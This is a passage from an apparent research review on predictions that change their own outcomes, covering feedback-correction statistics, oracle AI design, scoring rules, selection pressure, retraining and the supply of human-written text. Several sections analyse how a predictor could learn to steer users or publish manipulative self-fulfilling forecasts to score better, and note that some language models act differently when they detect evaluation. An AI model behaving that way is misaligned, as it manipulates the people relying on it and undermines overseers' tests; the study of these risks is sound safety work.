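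An analyst can get the same precision from fewer records by first removing the part of the outcome that she could have predicted anyway. If this removes three quarters of the variance, she needs only a quarter as many records.

The noise also makes the published predictions less accurate. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year in which a program made 100,000 predictions a week, and each week they subtracted the estimated feedback before publishing again. The random variation in the outcome had a spread of 1. With a noise spread of 0.1, the corrected predictions were erratic. A spread of 1.3 did too much damage to the predictions at the start, and 0.7 seemed about right. Noise that large might lead a search engine to choose a few advertisements badly, but a hospital could hardly add errors on that scale to its risk scores. A holdout withholds the score from only a few patients, but noise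 makes every patient's score slightly worse, and even a spread of five percentage points could push some of them across the threshold for treatment.

Chamandy and colleagues also assume that feedback depends only on the most recent prediction, and that it adds the same amount whatever the next prediction would otherwise have been. Wager and colleagues tested what happens when the second assumption fails by adding feedback to about 100,000 records from a real classifier's logs, using half a dozen rules that broke the assumption. The method still recovered the general shape of the feedback. This is encouraging, but the feedback was simulated, so the test does not show how much feedback the search engine really had.

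### From a slope to a baseline

Noise can show how outcomes change when a prediction goes up or down a little, but it does not directly show what would happen with no prediction. Wager and colleagues say that their experiment cannot identify the intercept, which is the overall level of the feedback. They set its average to zero, a choice they call rather arbitrary. If publishing a prediction, whatever its value, raised every later prediction by ten points, their method would not detect the increase.

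To get from the slope to the baseline, the analyst has to know which prediction has the same effect as no prediction. Suppose a group of patients has a published score of 60%, 42% of them deteriorate, and she has used noise to estimate the slope, α, at −0.3. If she assumes that a score of zero has the same effect as no score, the baseline is 42% + 0.3 × 60% = 60%. This is correct if the staff treat a share of patients equal to the score and would treat nobody without one. But doctors would take a score of zero to mean that a patient is safe, whereas without a score they might use their own judgement. If they would have treated a fifth of the group, with the same success, the baseline would be 54%.

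She also has to assume the slope stays the same down to zero. If the noise has a spread of five points, zero is twelve spreads below 60%, so she has no data near it.

### How small an effect can anyone detect?

Before correcting for an effect, an analyst may want to know whether there is one. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for use before a model exists. They assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If a is the rate of some outcome after one prediction and b the rate after the other, the minimum number of cases in each group is about

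N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The figure 3.841 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The test needs 22 cases in each group when the rates are 60% and 30%, about 2,070 when they are 60% and 57%, and about 205,000 when they are 60% and 59.7%. With groups of these sizes, the test would find a real effect only about half the time, so a careful study should at least double the number of cases.

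Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". A test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the records are clean. A small clinic could run the test, find none, and still have a score that changes one outcome in thirty. Their formula also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, so it could miss a prediction that helps some people and harms others equally.

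They argue that testing a model before deployment may be ethically preferable to testing one already in use. This is plausible for advertisements or product recommendations but harder to accept for patients, because the test would give doctors warnings chosen at random.

### Reweighting the cases that had no output

Some systems already withhold their output occasionally. A website might show no recommendation on a small share of visits, for example because it is testing a new page design. If the site recorded how likely this was on each visit, an analyst can estimate the baseline by inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a given visit has no recommendation, and the estimate is

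baseline = (1/n) × Σ 1(Aᵢ = 0) Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ = 0 | Xᵢ)

The sum runs over all n visits. Aᵢ = 0 means that visit i had no recommendation, and 1(Aᵢ = 0) is 1 for those visits and 0 for the rest. Each visit without a recommendation counts in inverse proportion to how likely it was to have none, so a visit with a 1% chance of having none counts as a hundred visits.

Suppose heavy users make 900,000 visits, each with a 1% chance of no recommendation, and casual users make 100,000 visits, each with a 10% chance. On visits without a recommendation, heavy users watch for 50 minutes and casual users for 10.

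| | Heavy users | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Visits without a recommendation | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each such visit | 100 | 10 |
| Minutes watched | 50 | 10 |

The unweighted average for the 19,000 visits without a recommendation is about 29 minutes. Weighting the visits gives 46 minutes, the correct average for a site where heavy users make nine in ten visits.

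The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of visit must have some chance of going without a recommendation. If heavy users always see one, the formula divides by zero and the records contain no direct evidence of what those users would watch without one. A very small chance is almost as bad, because a single visit that had a one in 10,000 chance of going without a recommendation, and did, counts 10,000 times.

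Weighting does not create evidence. If a site logs "no recommendation" on 1% of a million visits, only those 10,000 records bear directly on the baseline, and the other 990,000 add nothing to the weighted sum. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.01, ten times what it would be if all million visits had had no recommendation. The 10,000 visits are in effect a small holdout, and an analyst can use the rest only by making assumptions about how recommendations change behaviour.

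Analysts do not always need a complete account of the effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo for data from a randomised predictor. If a decision-maker has fairly simple goals and is choosing among fairly simple models, a simple description of how people respond is enough to pick the best model, however complicated their real response is. This helps a company decide which model to use next, but it does not recover what would have happened without any model.

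### Removing feedback from film ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) take the boldest version of the third view in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They try to recover people's own preferences from a single table of users' ratings of films or other items, without a log or randomness. They treat the observed table as the sum of true ratings and ratings that a recommender caused, and admit that separating the two requires strong assumptions.

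They assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated highly, and that users accept suggestions with a constant probability α. Accepted suggestions enter the table and influence the next round, but each round matters less than the one before. They also assume that the recommender has not changed a user's average rating very much, and that its influence never overwhelms true preferences. The observed table is then

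R_obs = R_true × (I + αS + α²S² + …)

where S measures how similar the items are according to the true ratings and I, the identity matrix, leaves the true ratings as they are. The later terms are the successive rounds of feedback.

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, breaks a table into separate patterns and gives the strength of each. One pattern might be that the same people like most science fiction films. Under the assumptions above, feedback leaves each pattern intact and changes only its strength, from s to

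s_obs = s / (1 − αs²)

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.1 hardly changes, but one of 0.5 rises to 0.67 and one of 0.9 rises to 4.7. Popular combinations of taste therefore look much more popular than they are. To undo this, Sinha and colleagues solve the equation for s and rebuild the table with the reduced strengths. This gives the true ratings only up to a scaling factor. They then plot each item's original ratings against the corrected ones and fit a straight line. The recommender probably influenced the ratings that stray from the line.

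In simulations with a thousand users and a hundred items, the method was good at picking out the recommended items. For real data, they calculated the share of ratings that the recommender seemed to have affected:

| Ratings | Known influence | Share apparently affected |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two datasets | No recommender | 5% and 4% |
| MusicLab songs, download counts hidden | No item recommender | 11% |
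| MusicLab songs, download counts shown | Other users' choices | 15% |
| Netflix films and television | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens films, three datasets | Recommender | 28%, 30% and 38% |

The order is sensible, as are some of the details. Television programmes on Netflix tended to have low scores, as one might expect if people choose a series because they already follow it. For 31 of 40 programmes with several seasons, the first season scored higher than the second, which fits the idea that a recommender introduces people to a series and they continue by themselves.

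This is decent evidence that the method detects feedback, but much weaker evidence that it recovers true preferences. Nobody knows what the Netflix users would have watched without recommendations, so there is nothing to compare the corrected table with. The method also finds some influence where no recommender existed and gives higher scores to ratings of beer and wine than of food. Sinha and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that features such as the age of a wine may produce a similar pattern.

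The choice of α raises the same difficulty as the hospital example at the start of this section. An observed strength of 0.67 corresponds to a true strength of 0.5 if α is 1, 0.56 if α is 0.5, and 0.67 if there is no feedback. The table of ratings fits all three. Sinha and colleagues use α = 1 for all the real data because it separates affected ratings from the others most clearly. That is reasonable for finding suspicious ratings, but it gives no reason to think the corrected table is the right one.

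Strong assumptions can be worth making when records are scarce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic on choosing a model whose deployment will change the data. If an analyst assumes the wrong form for that change, the resulting error never disappears, but her other errors shrink quickly as records accumulate. Methods that assume very little may need far more data to become useful. A slightly wrong correction can therefore be better than none, provided there is reason to believe the error is small.

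Recent theory has also begun to work out what can safely be concluded from contaminated data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops valid statistical inference for this setting, whereas most earlier work concentrated on the accuracy of predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well results from an app's existing users apply to all its potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while everyone else does the opposite, so the predictions look accurate in the data but are wrong for the wider population. They prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. But they also find, to their surprise, that retraining on distorted samples can improve the guarantees, which gives some support for using contaminated records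 rather than discarding them.

### What correction cannot repair

If nobody kept the AI system's outputs or can reconstruct them, their effects become part of the apparent relationship between people and outcomes. The Netflix method is meant to work without a log of the outputs, but it has to assume the strength of the feedback instead of measuring it.

Hidden common causes can mislead an analyst even when the log is complete. Suppose an old risk score used nurses' notes that the hospital later deleted. Patients who looked ill got higher scores and also deteriorated more often. Among patients with similar surviving records, those with higher scores will have done worse, so the analyst may conclude that the scores harmed them. Adding random noise to the scores would have avoided this problem, because the noise would have been unrelated to the notes, but the analyst can't add it to scores that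 doctors have already read.

People may also have changed permanently. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang assume that predictions affect the outcome Y but not the characteristics X. A video app can violate this assumption by recommending crime documentaries for three years to someone who had never watched one. An analyst may correctly estimate that this viewer would still watch a crime documentary tonight without a recommendation. To recover the viewer's earlier tastes, she would need records from before the three years began, or a reliable account of how each year changed those tastes.

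Effects that spread between people cause a different error. Suppose a health service scores everyone's risk of flu, and people with higher scores are more likely to get vaccinated. Suppose also that a person's own score lowers their risk by 2 percentage points, and everyone else's scores lower it by another 6 because fewer neighbours are infectious. If the service adds random noise to individual scores, an analyst can measure only the 2 points, because the noise in the neighbours' scores averages out. Adding those 2 points back to the recorded risk gives an estimate that is still 6 points below the baseline. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that ordinary records sometimes capture part of the missing effect, since people who influence one another are often alike and get similar predictions. To measure the rest, the health service would have to vary the scores of whole communities at once.

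## Whether training on untouched data makes a deployed system indifferent to its effects

Training a predictor on records it did not influence gives it no reward for steering outcomes, but it does not determine how the predictor will behave once people read its answers. More than one rule fits the records, and the predictor will follow whichever one it happened to learn.

### Rules that old records cannot tell apart

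A hypothetical system forecasts the chance that a small bank will fail within a year. Its training records predate it, and in them 10% of strong banks, 20% of average banks and 30% of weak banks failed. When the system publishes a forecast, depositors respond by withdrawing money, which raises the bank's chance of failure by half the forecast. A forecast of 40%, for example, adds 20 percentage points.

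The system might learn to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, or what will actually happen, including the effect of the forecast.

| Banks | Does anyone read the forecast? | Forecast as if unread | Forecast of what will happen | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, old records | No | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average, old records | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weak, old records | No | 30% | 30% | 30% |
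| Weak, today | Yes | 30% | 60% | 45% or 60%, depending on the forecast |

If the old records contain equal numbers of each kind of bank, both rules have an average squared error of 0.153 on them. A million more such records would not reveal a difference, because the rules disagree only about cases that old records cannot contain. Today, if the as-if-unread rule publishes its forecast of 30% for weak banks, 45% of them fail. If the other rule publishes its forecast of 60%, 60% fail. The other rule is more accurate here but causes more failures, and even the as-if-unread rule, which ignores its own influence, raises failures above the 30% baseline.

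The old records may well include depositors' reactions to newspaper rumours, so the system could learn from them that forecasts affect outcomes. But the records do not establish whether it should apply this to its own forecasts.

### Four kinds of oracle

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi and Johannes, considers an oracle trained on historical data and asks which of the many policies with equally low training loss it will learn. The post calls an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's effects, and consequence-aware if it considers them. An oracle is counterfactual if it predicts a world in which it has no influence, and factual if it predicts the real one. All four combinations are possible, so a counterfactual oracle can still be consequence-aware.

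| | Consequence-blind | Consequence-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Gives the 30% baseline and ignores what publishing it will do | Describes a world without readers, but shades the description for its effect on real readers |
| Factual | Predicts the real world without connecting the published forecast to itself | Chooses a forecast with its effects in view |

Rubi and Johannes illustrate the shaded description with a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the question is about fiction but may still answer in a way that impresses friends. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than a factual one only insofar as it is also consequence-blind.

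A factual oracle that is consequence-blind can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast. To predict the bank's future, it may model the system that will publish a forecast, which models another such system, and so on until the forecasts settle at 60%. One could break this chain by having the oracle assume that a much simpler program publishes a fixed number. If that number is 30%, the oracle predicts 45%.

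They also distinguish myopic oracles, which consider only the current prediction, from non-myopic ones, which consider how an answer will affect later predictions. Training on historical records doesn't determine which kind results either, because none of the oracle's answers affected which question came next. But an oracle that had learned to maximise its total accuracy over all future questions would do best by causing many easy questions to be asked in quick succession, and one that had learned to minimise its total error would do best by discouraging questions. Even a myopic oracle might behave like this if it took its own choice as evidence of what its copies would choose. It could then give a slightly worse answer now because, if every copy did the same, their predictions would be more accurate overall.

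Rubi and Johannes think complete consequence-blindness is ideal but unlikely to arise by default, and they do not know how to train for it. They are more hopeful about myopia, which they think could plausibly arise by default from many training procedures, although no current method can guarantee it or check for it. They also argue from simplicity. An oracle that seeks the highest expected score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out which report would score best. In the training data the honest report always scores best, so the second step does not raise the score and training may never produce it.

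This is a good reason to expect honest reports, but it doesn't determine which world they will describe. An honest oracle could publish either 30% or 60% for a weak bank.

### Two ways to break the tie

The Scientist AI design treats what happens if a forecast is released and what happens if it is withheld as separate queries, each with one ideal answer, so the user can choose which case to ask about. Bengio and colleagues say this turns the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into one of approximating the posterior closely enough.

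The predictor still has to infer the effects of its own forecasts from the effects of people's forecasts. To make this possible, Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. This is sensible, and probably the best anyone can do with old data. But depositors may trust an AI system more than they trusted a newspaper, and records from before the system existed can't show how much more.

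Erasure, in which the operators hide some answers until the outcome is known, provides evidence that breaks the tie. An erased case comes from the present, when people rely on the system and everything it can observe suggests that they will read its answer. Suppose the operators hide a random 1% of forecasts, and one of them is for a weak bank. A system that forecasts what will happen would have given the bank about a 60% chance of failing, since the forecast was 99% likely to be published. Such banks fail only 30% of the time when the forecast is hidden, so training on erased cases would correct the error. Rubi and Johannes point out that erasure could therefore teach something different from historical data, in which nothing suggested that anyone would read a forecast by the system.

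Training an oracle on cases where its answer was erased before anyone read it does not rule out a non-myopic oracle, meaning one that optimizes for its performance on later questions as well as the current one. Such an oracle could learn to describe the world as it would be if no one read its answer, and still distort some descriptions to bring about easier questions later.

### What accuracy scoring rewards

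A forecaster that publishes 60% because it expects 60% of weak banks to fail is at least reporting what it expects, but one that seeks the best accuracy score may not be. Under proper scoring rules, such as squared error, honest forecasts get the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasts that do affect the outcome in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, summarises two of their findings. Proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when outcomes are closer to certain, so a forecaster can gain by making outcomes more certain. The best-scoring forecast is also typically not one that remains correct once its own effect is counted.

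The weak bank shows both effects. If the system publishes a forecast p, the chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.5p and the expected squared error is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The error falls steadily as the forecast rises. It is 0.27 for a forecast of 30%, 0.24 for the self-consistent 60%, and 0.20 for 100%. The bank's true chance of failure after a forecast of 100% is 80%, so the best-scoring forecast is wrong as well as harmful. Forecasts had no effect in the old records, so this score-seeking rule would have given honest forecasts throughout them, and its training loss would also have been 0.153.

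When several forecasts are self-consistent, the score also favours one of them. Rubi and Johannes give an example in which forecasts of 80% and 30% would each come true if published. An oracle that maximises its expected score publishes 80%, because that forecast is closer to certainty. An oracle that simply reports its estimates has no preference between the two forecasts.

Hudson's remedy starts by asking for conditional predictions of what would happen under each action the user could take. If a forecast can affect the outcome only through the user's choice of action, then fixing the action removes the forecast's influence. But the predictor can now influence which action the user chooses. In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), a good outcome has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The user takes whichever action has the better forecast, and the predictor's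 score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it instead gives A only a 20% chance, the user takes B, which halves the chance of a good outcome but raises the predictor's expected score to −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson therefore has two or more predictors compete. With two, each one's final score is its own accuracy score minus the other's, and the user relies on the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor gives the false 20% for A and the other gives the true 50%. The user takes A, and the first predictor's expected final score is −0.22. If both give 20%, either can raise its expected final score by 0.22 by switching to 50%. A predictor no longer gains by steering the user to an action whose outcome is easier to predict, because that outcome is equally easy for its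 rival to predict. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of such a competition, the user takes the best action and all the predictors give honest forecasts for it.

Hudson found that competition removed learned manipulative behaviour from models faster and more completely than removing the incentive for it did. These were toy experiments, but they suggest that training on untouched data may not be very effective at correcting a system that has already learned to steer.

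The method also has drawbacks. Its main theorem assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities and that a forecast can have effects only through the action of a single decision-maker. The second assumption fails when thousands of anxious depositors respond to a forecast. The method also scores predictors on what happened after people acted on their predictions, so it gives up untouched data and breaks the rule of consequence-invariant training.

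### Selection can restore the incentive

Hudson lists four routes by which a system might come to exploit its influence even though training never ran a gradient through the effects of its predictions. Two of these are generalisation from historical data and selection pressure from outside gradient descent. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the second in the two-number prediction test, where an outer loop that copied the best learners restored an incentive that ordinary training had hidden.

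An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Compared with defecting, cooperating loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round, so the agent averages zero by always cooperating and loses half a point a round by always defecting. The experimenters set the agent to value only the present round, so it should defect. Under an ordinary learning algorithm it almost always did. With the outer loop added, cooperation often became common, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

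Cooperation is harmless here, but it means the agents were working for a future they were supposed to ignore. It emerged even when the outer loop acted after every round, and so never compared agents over a longer period. Even with no outer loop, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent's habits change slowly, so an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. The algorithm then credits the present choice with a point that the previous one earned.

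A learner cannot make this mistake with untouched records, because its own past choices are not in them. This gives fixed data an advantage over telling a system to be short-sighted. But Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a way of hiding the incentive, and warn that this approach is potentially brittle if developers do not understand what could reveal the incentive.

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner makes its current environment easier, the next learner benefits, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals. Hudson's competition relies on the same idea. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to normal, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

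It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. When an outer loop selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger version of it would fail. Users' susceptibility is an assumption of the simulation, so the result concerns how much selection adds to the drift.

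### From one training run to the next

LawZero's design lets developers add later observations to the dataset for the next run, so a system's influence could pass between runs through the data. It could also pass through the developers' decisions about which models and designs to keep.

Suppose 30% of weak banks failed before the bank forecaster published any forecasts. It then publishes 60% for every weak bank, and 60% of them fail. If the new records leave out the forecasts, the next predictor may learn only that weak banks have become twice as likely to fail. Bengio and colleagues' design should do better because the enlarged dataset keeps the old records. A predictor trained on the old and new records together can treat the forecasts as a possible cause of the rise, but it cannot be sure, since the economy may have worsened in the meantime.

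The developers' decisions are harder to deal with. A company will tend to keep designs whose forecasts came true and drop the rest, even if the forecasts did so because people acted on them. Customers and investors make similar choices, and Hudson counts economic competition among the selection pressures that could produce steering. Together, these choices resemble the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with people doing the selecting.

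Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors. Taken literally, this would forbid a developer from abandoning a design because its models had hurt people, and no responsible company could accept that. So deployment outcomes probably do affect selection across training runs, even if they play no part in any single run.

The strongest reply is that such selection is weak unless each model inherits something from the last. Choosing the best of eight models can make any given trait at most eight times as likely. That gain is lost if the next eight start from random parameters, but if they are slight variations on the last winner, ten rounds could make the trait up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments was powerful largely because it copied the models' parameters many times in one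 run. The Scientist AI starts from scratch and keeps no memory between queries that could carry a plan from one answer to the next.

This reply seems convincing for a developer who trains each model from scratch, but it does not help one who fine-tunes each model from its predecessor. Even a developer who starts with new parameters is likely to reuse the prior, the rules for sorting records into facts and claims, and many other choices that earlier results helped shape.

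### Does retraining forget its starting point?

If a first model had a tendency to steer, its marks on the data might pass that tendency to its successors. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives conditions under which the influence of the first model fades. In the simplest version, the average outcome is αf* + βh. Here αf* is the stable signal, the part that does not depend on the model, h is the published prediction and β is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining minimises squared error plus a penalty δ on the squared size of the predictions, which gives

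fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Suppose the stable signal is 10 minutes, β is 0.5 and there is no penalty. If the first model predicts 100 minutes, successive retrainings give 60, 40, 30 and 25, and the predictions settle at 20. If it predicts zero, they rise through 10, 15 and 17.5 to the same 20. The distance from 20 halves with each retraining, so a peculiarity of the first model has no lasting effect, but the feedback leaves the final prediction at twice the stable signal.

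When β is 2, plain retraining makes the predictions keep growing, from 100 to 210 and then 430. With a penalty of 3, they fall and settle at 5. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is. If some stable signal exists, the final predictions are proportional to it, so the platform would rank its videos correctly even if every predicted watch time were wrong.

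That guarantee assumes feedback is equally strong for every video. Without a penalty, a 10-minute video with feedback of 0.5 settles at 20 and ranks above a better 12-minute video with feedback of 0.2, which settles at 15.

Hardt also shows how to recover the stable signal from two retrainings. In the sequence 100, 60, 40, the prediction falls by 40 and then by 20. The ratio of the two changes gives the strength of the feedback, β = 0.5, so the stable signal is 60 − 0.5 × 100 = 10. This method needs no holdout or added noise, but viewers' tastes and their response to predictions must stay the same from one round to the next. Hardt shows that if they change, the ratio no longer gives β.

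The paper applies the same approach to language models trained repeatedly on mixtures of real and model-generated data, and works out when the starting model's influence disappears. In all these cases, each new model is simply the best fit to its training data. Hardt's results therefore ease the worry about tendencies passed on through data, but not about developers who choose between models according to what happened after release.

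### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the disagreement about rules fairly directly. They could train one language model from scratch on records that predate it and another on erased cases, then ask both for forecasts in a setting where the researchers control how outcomes respond to the forecasts. The candidate answers would need to be far apart, as in the bank example, where a forecast of 30% would indicate the as-if-unread rule, 60% a forecast of what will happen, and 100% a search for the best score. Researchers should also vary whether the model has reason to believe that anyone will read its answer. To study selection across runs, they could then repeatedly select the models with the lowest error after release over several generations, copying the parameters in one version of the experiment and starting afresh in the other.

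The result for a small model might not hold for a larger one, because extra drift appeared only in Krueger and colleagues' more accurate recommenders. A capable model might also recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some language models can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

Parts of this experiment have been run. Krueger and colleagues tested selection with very small learners, using a one-layer network as the recommender. Hudson tested competition and the removal of incentives in a toy environment. Rubi and Johannes offer analysis but no experiments, as do Bengio and colleagues. None of the four works reports the full test on a current language model.

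## How much text free of AI influence remains

The experiment just described and the Scientist AI would both need a large body of text that AI systems had not shaped. A page that predates a new model may still come from an older one, whose habits the new model can learn.

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, compares text free of AI influence to low-background steel. Steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945 is free of fallout, and makers of nuclear and medical sensors came to depend on it. Burden and colleagues consider text collected before 2022, when generative AI became widely available, scarce in the same way.

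The comparison with old steel is only partly right, because using the steel leaves less for others, whereas anyone can copy a public archive of text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived the public web regularly since 2008 and gives its snapshots away. The comparison fits private collections better, because email and messaging services hold huge amounts of writing from before 2022 that newcomers cannot get. Burden and colleagues fear this will entrench the companies that own those services.

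### Dates, authors and detectors

A developer can accept a text because it dates from before a cutoff, because a known person wrote it, or because a detector classifies it as human-written. Each of these tests wrongly accepts some text that AI influenced.

A date printed on a page is weak evidence because, as Burden and colleagues warn, anyone can change it. Most pages don't have one. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from Common Crawl for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and only 10% to 15% had a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's account of the method. The date an archive captured a page is much better evidence, because a snapshot from 2021 cannot contain text from 2025.

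But even a reliable date rules out only the influence of AI systems that came later. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention in *Data Feedback Loops* that Google researchers had already begun to watermark their translation program's output, for fear that the program would train on its own translations. Early language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 also put some text on the web before 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat the amount as negligible in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021, and it flagged two.

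That may be less reassuring than it seems. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the previous version of the same detector in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* and found that it missed text from two old OpenAI models, of a kind that predates chatbots. If version 4 has the same weakness, the check could have missed the kind of machine text that existed at the time.

AI can also contaminate old text when it is digitized. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used a program built on the language model Llama 3 to correct scanning errors in old documents. They say it rarely changes correct words, but on badly damaged pages it can rewrite the text instead of correcting it. The digital copy of a newspaper from 1850 may therefore contain sentences written by a model.

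Text by a known human author may still have been written with AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews that human experts were asked to write for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because an AI detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the matter is unresolved.

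Detectors look for patterns that are more common in machine writing, but some people write that way too. When Visokay and colleagues ran an open detector, Open Pangram, on pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. Detectors are also unreliable on very short passages, so they are little help with most comments and posts.

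### The size of the documented collections

Common Corpus contains text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers and computer code. Langlais and colleagues count about 2 trillion tokens in it. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about 0.8 of a word in English. The metadata record the year each historical text was created, so a developer can train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Other parts are recent, including some financial documents from as late as 2024.

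In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including American patents since 1782, British parliamentary debates since 1918 and books published before 1929. They avoided datasets written by language models because it is unclear whether anyone can license such text. Their checks establish a document's licence but not its date. The collection, assembled in late 2024, also includes pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots and machine transcripts of 1.1 million videos.

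These collections are large enough to train a useful model. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size trained with a similar amount of computation. But Langlais and colleagues report that leading models with published details, such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3, were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. That is 7 to 18 times the size of Common Corpus.

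The total stock of human text is far bigger. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; later revised with figures for 2024) estimates it from the size of Google's index, using about 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each value, gives 510 trillion, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

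Much of this text is too low in quality to use, but good text can be used more than once. After adjusting for both, Villalobos and colleagues estimate an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would exhaust the stock around 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. This is an estimate of how much human text exists, but a developer who wants clean text can use only what somebody can identify as human.

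Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much clean public text exists. They cite another team's 2023 dataset of 5 trillion tokens, filtered and deduplicated from Common Crawl when almost none of the web was AI-written. They also put the whole of Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens and believe that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable, so a less strict selection might yield 13 to 52 trillion, though some of it would date from after 2022. Repeating text during training can help as much as having up to about five times as much of it. There therefore seems to be enough clean text to train a model on the scale of those that companies documented in 2025, but the supply is fixed, while training sets more than double every year.

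### How much of the web is AI-written

Developers who need more or newer text have to take it from the web, where some of it is now written with the help of language models. The best recent measurements differ because they count different things.

Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 and counted those that AI had written or edited. Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive to sample English pages near the time they first appeared. The marketing firm Graphite examined 55,400 English articles and listicles published between January 2020 and March 2026, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

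| Source | Pages | Share AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 snapshot | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, same snapshot | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 snapshot | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
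| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles since early 2025 | About half (mainly AI-written) |

The 33% and the 10% are hard to reconcile, as both describe English pages in the same archive a month apart, and both rest largely on Open Pangram. Part of the difference is that Visokay and colleagues correct for the detector's errors. They fit a detailed statistical model, but the simplest form of such a correction is

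true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

where f is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags and s is the share of AI pages that it catches. Visokay and colleagues estimate s at 72.5% for fully AI-written English text. Pew's figure for f is about 1%. If the detector caught 72.5% of the AI pages in Pew's sample too, the 10% would rise to only about 13%.

The threshold probably explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's sample, so they presumably also count more pages that a model only lightly edited. They also leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters. The share of "AI-written" pages depends a good deal on how much help from a model is enough for a page to be counted.

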